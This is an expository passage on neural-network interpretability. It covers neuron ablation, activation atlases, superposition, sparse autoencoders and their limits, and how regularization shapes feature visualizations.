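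In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the test to groups of channels. They studied the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. For the class "ski resort", they tested the network only on separating ski resorts from everything else, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
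|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 barely reduced the network's accuracy across all 365 classes, from 53.3% to 52.6%. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured the changes in accuracy on separate ones, so the results can't be explained by the ranking overfitting to the test images.

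They also found that the most interpretable channels were those that mattered to many classes, which fits the earlier results. A snow detector helps identify ski resorts, glaciers and much else, so its class selectivity is modest even though its meaning is clear and its effect is large.

### Spare copies and mixed layers

The effect of removing one neuron can also understate its importance if other neurons do the same job. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that most practical networks have many redundant neurons, so removing a single one often has a negligible effect. They ranked neurons by measures such as class selectivity and removed them cumulatively, starting from one end of the ranking.

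They confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to importance when all the neurons in a network were ranked together. But within a single layer, selectivity was positively correlated with importance, at least in networks that replace negative totals with zero. They explained the difference by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Selectivity generally rises towards the output, while Morcos and colleagues had found that removing neurons near the input does more damage. When the layers are pooled, unselective neurons look important simply because many of them are in the early layers.

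This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer separately and found no relationship in the later ones. Removing neurons cumulatively may have revealed effects that removing them one at a time missed. The networks also differed, since Amjad and colleagues used small ones in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

### Training networks to be less selective

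Even a careful removal experiment starts from a finished network, in which training has adjusted every other neuron to the presence of the one removed. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing the training itself. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, and they added a second term to it:

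loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

One of their networks was an 18-layer classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without the new term, it had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original 51.57%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with only a 2% change in accuracy, while rewarding selectivity made their networks perform worse.

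Training might have satisfied the penalty by rotating the axes, which would move the selectivity from single neurons to combinations of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the penalized and ordinary networks using a measure that ignores rotation, and found that the networks still differed. They also searched each layer for the combination of channels with the highest class selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely rotated selectivity away from the neurons.

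In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed nearly the same whatever the penalty. Some combination of channels close to the output could still be about as selective as before, and a researcher who examined only single channels could miss it.

The results show that an image classifier can work without strongly class-selective neurons. Ordinary networks may still use the ones they have, as the removal experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity only for classes, so a network trained their way could still have clear detectors for fur or snow.

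Together, the experiments support examining neurons before arbitrary directions, but not examining neurons alone. Black and colleagues cite polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons researchers came to prefer directions. They add that methods for simplifying data often find directions that encode a single feature, and that neuroscientists have found or proposed similar codes spread over many neurons in several parts of the brain.

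Directions may not be the final answer either. In a purely linear network, doubling the activations in one layer would double their effect on every later layer and change nothing else. In a real network, doubling them can switch some later neurons on and others off. The same direction may therefore have different effects at different strengths, which a single picture of it would not show.

### Grouping neurons for one image

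Researchers at Google tried two ways of choosing combinations of neurons without guesswork. The first, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, was mainly meant to reduce the amount of information. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wanted to show a user what a layer detects in a photograph, but tens of thousands of neurons are too many to look at, and even hundreds of channels can be overwhelming. Many of them become more or less active together, so it makes sense to group them.

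They found the groups by matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. For mixed4a, the table A has one row for each of the 196 positions in the image and one column for each of the 512 channels:

A ≈ W · H

If the researcher asks for six groups, H has six rows, each a weighted combination of the 512 channels and therefore a direction in activation space. W has six columns, each a map of where in the image that group is active. Together, W and H contain 4,248 numbers, compared with 100,352 in A. A computer searches for the W and H whose product is closest to A.

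Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used a version that allows no negative numbers in W or H. This makes the approximation less efficient, since one group can't cancel out part of another. In their experience, though, the resulting groups seemed more independent and more meaningful. Activations in this network are never negative, so the restriction suits the data.

Any grouping in such an interface loses some detail, and the researcher has to decide what the groups should preserve. They can reproduce the activations, which show what the network detected, or the attributions, which show what contributed to its answer, and the two can differ.

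A further restriction, which matters more for polysemantic neurons, is that the groups explain only one image. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that reusing them on another would not be effective. In a photograph of a cat, the channel that responds to cats and cars would probably be grouped with other channels that respond to cats. The group's meaning would seem clear, and the method would describe the photograph well without revealing that the channel also responds to cars. Olah and colleagues pointed to other research on directions that keep their meaning across a whole dataset, which they thought would be especially helpful for studying many images at once.

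### Mapping a million activations

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. Letters are enough to write any English word, but a reader learns more about what English can express by seeing which letters commonly form words. The activation atlas therefore shows combinations of activations that occur across many images.

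Each of the atlas's million samples is an activation vector, which lists every channel's activation at one position in a photograph and is therefore a point in activation space. A method called UMAP arranges these points on a flat map. The map is divided into a grid, and each picture in the atlas shows the average of the vectors in one cell.

To make the picture, they changed the usual objective. Let v be the average vector for a cell and h the vector that the candidate image produces. The search raises this quantity:

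(h · v) · (cos θ)ⁿ

Here θ is the angle between h and v, and its cosine is 1 when they point the same way. With the dot product alone, an image could score well by producing very large activations that only roughly match v. Multiplying by the cosine favors images whose activations have the same proportions across channels as v.

The researchers also estimated which classes each cell supports. For each sampled vector, they multiplied each activation by how fast a class's score would rise with it, summed the products, and averaged these sums over the cell. In mixed5b, the layer just before the output, class scores depend linearly on the activations, so these contributions are fairly easy to compute. In earlier layers, the method gives an approximation.

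The maps show how the network reuses its features. In mixed4d, the activations that support "fireboat" fall into clusters that look like windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly, so at this depth the water and crane clusters, rather than the windows, point towards a boat. Other features merge in later layers. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but they seem to fuse into one activation by mixed5b.

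### Baseballs and sharks' mouths

Choosing combinations from real activations did not get rid of mixing. When Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compared the atlas regions for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", they found a round, shiny, metallic shape on the scuba diver side that also strongly supported a third class, "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. Similarly, the baseball-like feature that supports "great white shark" supported "baseball" most strongly.

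When the researchers enlarged the baseball pasted beside the grey whale, the model's top classification changed again, from "great white shark" to "baseball". In the larger test of ten patches, choosing the best of the four corners and the best size for each image raised the success rate from about two in five to about one in two. They compared the results with patches of random noise to check that the pasted pictures weren't simply covering up evidence for the original class.

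The overall success rate does not measure how common mixed features are. One of the pairs was "frying pan" and "wok", for which the patch was a picture of noodles. The researchers suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. In that case the network had learned to associate noodles with woks, without any detector necessarily confusing noodles with something else. The patches also came from comparisons that looked promising, and the researchers stressed that many comparisons reveal no such weakness. They tested only one network.

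*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls the baseball and locomotive features "multi-use" and describes them as reacting to very different concepts that look alike. Such features probably don't count as polysemantic, because a visible property connects the things they respond to. Red stitching on a white ball resembles white teeth against a pink mouth, and the baseball feature may respond to one visual pattern found in both. Similarly, the fur detector in mixed4a responds to a spoon with the right texture.

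The network uses this feature in two ways, to raise the score for a ball and to raise the score for a shark. No layers remain after mixed5b to distinguish the two, so the network can only weigh this feature against the others in the final sum. An auditor who labelled the feature "shark's mouth" would be wrong about its effect on photographs of baseball, even if the picture correctly showed the pattern that excites it. The label "red and white stitching" would describe the pattern correctly, but the auditor might still not guess that the feature affects the score for sharks. A feature with one appearance and two uses can therefore cause much the same trouble for safety as a polysemantic neuron.

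Tracing the feature back to its upstream neurons, as Bağcı and colleagues do, could help show whether the network represents stitching and teeth as a single pattern.

### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can show only the activations in its sample. The million photographs came from the ImageNet training set, so the atlas would not show a response to something absent from that set. The researchers chose the training set because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognize. Someone who wants to know how the network behaves on other kinds of images needs to sample those images. Sample size was less of a problem, since they found that 100,000 activations were often enough.

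Averaging can also hide features. If a grid cell contains a common pattern and a rare one, the picture will mostly show the common one. Averaging could also blend two patterns into something the network never represents. The pasted baseball is useful here because it tested the mixture on the network itself, not just on the averaged picture.

The researcher chooses the size of the cells, and Carter, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a poor choice can hide important features. The map also depends on the method used to flatten the points and on that method's settings. Carter and colleagues tried standard clustering methods, which group the vectors in the original space and so don't need a flat map, but rejected them partly because the pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a display, but they tend to favour arrangements that are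 easy to read over those that best describe the network.

A flat map also distorts distances. The researchers traced smooth paths across it, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but noted that they didn't know what these paths look like in the original space. Maps of different layers don't line up, so a reader can't follow a feature from one layer to the next by its position.

The largest loss is information about how features combine. A layer's activation vectors are built from a few hundred channels that can combine in an enormous number of ways. To keep this manageable, the atlas shows only combinations that occurred in the sample, each as a single picture. A reader can see that a cell looks like a shark's mouth, but not which channels produce that picture or which of them also contribute to a distant cell. The researchers wrote that the original compositional structure is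 completely lost, and that atlases don't really help people think about new combinations. They suspected that some form of matrix factorization might recover part of the structure, but did not yet know how.

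## Superposition as an explanation of mixed neurons

The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to both cats and cars is that the network has fewer neurons than features to represent. Layer mixed4e has 832 channels, so it can give each of 832 features its own channel, but it can represent many more if their directions overlap slightly. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store extra features this way, and the overlap adds little error when the features that share neurons rarely occur together.

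### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and an input can contain up to three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Unlike the neurons of InceptionV1, A and B can have negative activations. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and any two directions are 120 degrees apart:

feature 1: (1, 0)
feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

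| Features present | A, B | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After discarding negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a feature occurs alone, this simple readout recovers it exactly, even though A's activation depends on all three features and B's on two. When two features occur together, it gives each at half strength. A more complex readout could still identify the pair, since each pair produces a different combination of activations. But when all three occur together, they cancel out, and no readout can distinguish that case from an empty input, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

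Sharing neurons works better when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, sharing gives an average squared error, summed over the features, of about 0.00015 per input. Giving two features a neuron each and always reporting the third as absent gives an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. Sharing has the larger error only when each feature is present in more than about 46% of inputs.

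A larger layer can fit many more features. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Two features in such directions interfere with each other far less than in the example.

### A car detector that disappears

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues studied circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. One of their circuits in InceptionV1 seems to show superposition. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The weights spread this car signal over several neurons in the next layer, which has no dedicated car detector. Those neurons mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs.

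"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) argues that the network was not simply failing to separate cars from dogs, because it had a clean car neuron one layer earlier. The paper suggests that mixing the two features lets the network use fewer neurons, and that a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. The weights show where the car signal goes, but not whether a shortage of neurons is the reason.

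In the article, Olah and colleagues also rejected the idea that unit 55 of mixed4e responds to some subtle common property. The visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, which looked to them like separate things.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda" because they make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that a researcher can't consider separately. The paper expressed hope that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network into one with pure features or train networks that don't mix features.

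### Toy models with known features

In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to check a theory against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features and training small networks to compress and recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)
loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The input x lists the values of n features. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. W compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers, and column i of W is the direction of feature i. The second line is the readout from the worked example with an adjustable offset b added. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a negative b can remove small amounts of interference. Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, sets how much an error on that feature counts.

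In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network kept the five most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A network without the final ReLU never stored more than five features, because interference always increased the loss at least as much as storing extra features reduced it.

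Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. In the worked example, each feature gets 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features had exactly this value, while others had ½ (opposite pairs) or ⅖ (pentagons). They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

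The hidden layer of this first model has no meaningful neurons, since rotating its axes changes nothing. When the researchers applied a ReLU there as well, features began to line up with individual neurons. If features were common, each neuron represented one of them. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons.

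In another model, which had to compute the absolute value of each input, many neurons combined one strongly weighted feature with one or more weaker ones. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from the strongly weighted feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. Feature visualization would therefore tend to show the strongly weighted feature and miss the others.

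These experiments show that superposition can occur and that sparsity encourages it. Elhage and colleagues considered their predictions consistent with what researchers had seen in real networks, but wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize".

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition differs from polysemanticity in that it describes how features share a space rather than how a neuron responds. Shi and colleagues define features as superposed if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover their values. Two features at right angles don't meet this definition, even if they lie 45 degrees from the neuron axes and each neuron responds to both. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, for example in word embeddings, where the axes have no special meaning.

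The remedy depends on whether the features are merely rotated or superposed. If they are rotated, a researcher needs to find new axes, at most as many as there are neurons, whereas superposed features require more directions than the layer has dimensions.

Neurons can also become mixed by accident, even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. In such networks, Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and that noise or a sparsity penalty during training could keep them there. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives another possible cause in language models, which divide words into pieces, and the same piece can contribute to several meanings. Researchers can also overestimate superposition because of the shared word forms that Ait Hou and Hwa tested for.

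The evidence from trained networks is suggestive. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the early layers of language models that responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they examined. Superposition predicts this pattern, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. However, Yıldırım (2026) found that widening the set of candidate features in a time-series forecasting network changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and concluded that superposition was unnecessary there.

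Shi and colleagues, who report both studies, found no measurement of how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. They also found no trained network in which anyone had counted more recoverable features than dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train networks that don't have it, find the feature directions after training, or combine the two. In their toy models, a penalty on hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. They expected that removing it from real language models would greatly reduce performance, because those models store many very rare features, such as facts about people who are only modestly well known.

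Most later work has therefore left the network unchanged and searched for directions in its activations. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first.

1. The researcher runs many inputs through the original network and records one layer's activations for each, a list h of m numbers.
2. The autoencoder expands h into a much longer list, z = ReLU(Uh + b). Each entry is a candidate feature. Researchers call it a latent, because they still have to show that it matches a feature of the network.
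3. It rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and the latent sets how much of that direction to add.
4. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to lower the sum of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

5. The researcher examines the inputs that activate each latent, describes what they share, and tests the description on new inputs.

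The penalty leads the autoencoder away from the neuron axes. In the worked example, feature 2 alone produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). To rebuild them from the neuron axes, an autoencoder needs one latent for negative A and one for positive B, with a combined strength of 1.37. A single latent along feature 2's own direction can rebuild them with a strength of 1. If features usually occur alone, the penalty therefore favours the three original directions, without any need for labels.

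The penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be, because it grows with their values. Several later designs avoid this. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues showed that this method produced interpretable latents in language models. According to Shi and colleagues, within about a year researchers had trained autoencoders with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of the Claude latents were ever active. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. When they held selected latents at a high or low value, the model's output changed to match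 the latents' descriptions. Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because the interventions worked, so the results don't show how reliable a typical latent is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test. They trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which gender always predicted profession. A person then examined the 67 latents in a small language model, Pythia-70M, that most affected the classifier, and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of random latents left it at 24.4%. The descriptions of the latents were accurate enough to help fix the classifier, at least for this task.

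Autoencoders also work on image models, as the split neurons in InceptionV1 showed. In image generators, Cassano and colleagues (2026) found that latents could locate an unwanted concept in a picture, but suppressing them to remove the concept was less successful. Suppression left visible faults in 43% to 61% of images, compared with 1% or 2% for the unmodified generators. When they used the latents only to find the affected patches and replaced those patches another way, one method's fault rate fell from 57% to 16.3%.

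### Activity that the latents miss

An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to results from autoencoders of different widths on another model, Gemma 2 9B. The curve levels off with about 19% unexplained, though this extrapolates beyond the widths they tested. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted their language model when they removed the unexplained part from its main stream of activations.

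A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the directions are right. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents. Two popular designs accounted for about 67% of the variation but closely matched only three of the directions. TopK autoencoders recovered 99.9% of the directions on the same kind of data. When some features were much more common than others, recovery ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the design.

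Karvonen and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test on a network trained on chess moves, where the position on the board supplies known features. Their best autoencoders scored 0.48 for how well individual latents tracked these features. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the activations contained most of the information the autoencoders missed. Autoencoders scored only 0.11 on a network with random weights, which suggests that autoencoders detect something the trained network has learned.

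### Features that split or fall silent

Sparsity doesn't always favour the true features. When features 1 and 2 of the worked example occur together, they produce the activations (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. Two separate latents would need a combined strength of 2 to rebuild it, but a single latent for the pair needs only 1. If the pair is common enough, training can favour the single latent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such mixing, which depends on how often features occur together rather than on whether they are correlated.

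Chanin and colleagues found a related problem they call absorption. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate latent for "short" carried the "begins with S" signal for that word. With one latent active instead of two, the reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is smaller. Someone who looked only at the first latent's strongest examples would have no reason to suspect a gap.

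Autoencoders can also split one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues (2025) built a dataset with exactly two underlying features and found that a set of 1,000 random latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible pair. So the finer distinctions that appear in a wider autoencoder may not come from the network.

The Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption by requiring the first latents in its list to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. On the first-letter task, its absorption score was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary design, but it explained two percentage points less of the variation. The researcher imposes this structure, and the network may not organize its features that way.

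### Repeated runs and simple baselines

If latents were the network's own features, autoencoders trained from different random starts should find the same ones. How often they do depends on the method. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a similar direction in the second. Some other training objectives give different latents on each run. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the stable latents carry most of the useful information, while the unstable ones tend to respond to rare surface details. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a "massive improvement" in stability from a new training method, but calls the result still far from perfect.

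Agreement between runs would not show that the latents are basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions from a first one, and it rebuilt about 55% of their variation from a set of 2,304. Many latents that looked basic may therefore be combinations of others.

Korznikov and colleagues questioned the scores. They fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. They then tested how well a language model could use a description of a latent to predict when it would be active. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and normal ones 0.90. Makelov and colleagues had used a stricter test, measuring whether changing a few latents could alter a language model's answer in a specific way on one well-understood task. Autoencoders with random directions did markedly worse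 on that test, so training does improve the directions for some purposes.

Simpler methods often do better than latents when the researcher already knows what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that use latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. They expected latents to help when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, but logistic regression was better on average in all four cases. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, scored from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.894, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and using latents scored 0.165.

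Part of that gap came from how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select them and came close to a benchmark based on retraining the model, but remained below prompting. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, add that latents can still help researchers explore a model when they have no particular concept in mind, whereas someone has to specify what a classifier should detect.

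### Newer methods

Some researchers now look for groups of directions instead of single ones. In several language models, Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder tends to cover such a shape with many latents that each detect a small part of it. Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for small groups of directions in InceptionV1 and two newer image models. These groups did better than single directions on a measure that rewards short descriptions of the data.

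Transcoders use sparse latents to predict a layer's output from its input, instead of reconstructing the activations at one point, so a researcher can trace how one latent affects another. In an 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) connected such latents across layers and found that 61% of the traced influence from input to output ran only through latents. The rest passed through parts that the method had not explained. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used graphs of these connections to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

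A third approach splits the weights into simple parts, only a few of which should matter for any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model with 67 million parameters. They found between 6,500 and 7,000 active parts even when they allowed eight times as many candidates. In comparable transcoders, the number of active latents grew with the number allowed. This suggests the method splits features less arbitrarily than transcoders do. But they also found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

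### How far the 2017 obstacle has been removed

Choosing meaningful directions is still an obstacle, though a smaller one than in 2017, when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had almost no idea how to do it. Researchers can now generate millions of candidate directions automatically, even for very large models, and on standard tests these are easier to interpret than single neurons. Some have helped researchers find and repair specific faults.

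No method yet provides a complete list of a network's features, or shows that the directions it finds are the ones the network uses. Shi and colleagues reviewed the questions that researchers posed about superposition in 2022 and 2025. They concluded that large-scale feature searches are feasible but don't reliably return a model's own directions. They also found no trained network with a substantial, independently established list of features, so researchers can't yet measure how much a search of a real model has missed.

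## How the choice of regularization changes the picture

Researchers have to constrain the image to get a recognizable picture from optimization, whether they study a neuron, a direction or an autoencoder's latent. Different constraints can give very different pictures of the same neuron.

### Why the search ends in noise

An image optimized without constraints fills with high-frequency noise, in which brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* calls the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects in photographs tends to appear as well, but the noise still dominates, and careful tuning of the step size does not remove it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly,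 to make a network give a wrong answer.

Noise excites neurons so strongly partly because tiny changes add up. Yosinski and colleagues cite research that attributes these noisy images to the nearly linear way networks respond to small changes in their input. An InceptionV1 input image has 150,528 values. If a small shift in each value raises a neuron's activation by 0.001, together the shifts raise it by about 150, even if they don't form a recognizable object.

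Layers that shrink the grid of positions favour fine patterns in particular. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time, so some pixels can affect the output through more filter positions than others. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which a filter one pixel wide moves in steps of two, so it reads only a quarter of the pixels and only those receive any gradient. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has a similar effect. If a window contains 3, 5, 1 and 2, the 5 receives the whole gradient and the others receive none, whereas average pooling would give each a quarter. Each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, and the search carries that pattern into the image.

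In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradients contain at different depths of a ResNet-50. The amount jumped at each max-pooling layer and was lower when they replaced max pooling with average pooling. The trend was similar in an untrained ResNet-50, so some of the noise comes from the network's design, regardless of what it has learned.

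Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another explanation. On ImageNet photographs, the activations of the five coarsest edge detectors in the first layer of their networks averaged 90, while those of the five finest averaged 5.4. A neuron in the next layer may need larger weights for the fine detectors to make use of both kinds. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would favour fine patterns.

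### One neuron, two pictures

Suppose a neuron's activation is l + 3h, where l is the strength of a coarse pattern in the image and h is the strength of a fine one. Suppose also that in photographs the fine pattern is typically about a third as strong, so both contribute about equally.

The gradient is (1, 3). Without a penalty, each step therefore adds three times as much of the fine pattern as of the coarse one, and the activation rises without limit. To get a definite answer, the researcher subtracts a penalty and looks for the largest value of

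l + 3h − a·l² − b·h²

At the maximum both derivatives are zero, so 1 − 2a·l = 0 and 3 − 2b·h = 0. The best image has l = 1/(2a) and h = 3/(2b).

| Penalty | Best image (l, h) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | (1, 3) | 10 |
| a = 0.5, b = 5 | (1, 0.3) | 1.9 |

The first picture shows mostly the fine pattern and the second mostly the coarse one, although the neuron has not changed.

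A penalty also amounts to an assumption about what images are like. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting a penalty R has the same effect as assuming a prior in which the probability of an image is proportional to exp(−R). In the example, setting b = 0.5 means assuming that fine patterns vary as much as coarse ones, and setting b = 5 means assuming that they vary about a third as much. The assumption with b = 5 fits the photographs better, but the resulting picture could still mislead a viewer, because its faint fine pattern supplies 0.9 of the activation of 1.9.

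### From no constraint to real photographs

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arrange the methods on a spectrum from optimization without constraints, which produces adversarial examples, to searching a dataset for real images. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations, but the pictures have less to do with how the network behaves in real use. Strong constraints give more realistic pictures but can bring back misleading correlations, such as the lawn that appears with a dog. Three families of constraint lie between the two ends.

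The first family penalizes high frequencies. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels gives a row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 a score of 3, and a row with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 a score of 1. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. It is equivalent to penalizing the squared strength of each pattern, with a larger weight for finer patterns, as in the worked example with b = 5. Both methods also suppress real fine detail such as edges. A bilateral filter reduces this problem somewhat because it smooths the image while preserving edges.

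Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operations. One shrinks all pixel values a little at each step, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating. The other two set some pixels to zero so that only the main object remains. One of them removes faint pixels, and the other removes pixels that contribute little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four. For the class "gorilla", one of the four gives smooth, low-frequency pictures, another gives fine detail, and a third shows only a few important regions. They thought one combination was best overall, but found that looking at all four often gave a better understanding.

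They chose these settings because the pictures were recognizable. A researcher can compare a class neuron's picture with the name of the class. A hidden neuron has no such label, and a setting that makes gorillas recognizable could remove the detail that a hidden neuron detects.

A constraint can affect how many objects appear. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that optimized images tend to repeat fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, but that heavy smoothing produces a single blurry object in the middle. Their "center-biased" method therefore starts with heavy smoothing and then refines the centre of the image more than the edges. The results had far fewer repeated fragments and looked more like training photographs, but they don't show that the neuron responds most to one object in the centre.

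The second family makes small random changes to the image before each step, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling it, so the image has to activate the neuron on average over many slightly different versions. Consider a detector with weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 for four neighbouring pixels. A matching stripe pattern gives a total of 4, but shifting the stripes by one pixel gives −4, so the average is zero. Stripes four pixels wide would keep half their effect on a matching detector after the same shift. Random changes therefore remove patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. For the same reason, they can weaken a pattern whose exact position, angle or size matters to the neuron.

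Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured the effect of these changes by applying the 2017 method to the output classes of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. Removing the random changes raised the average logit that the pictures reached from 3.2 to 12.4, but made the pictures less similar to real images of the class.

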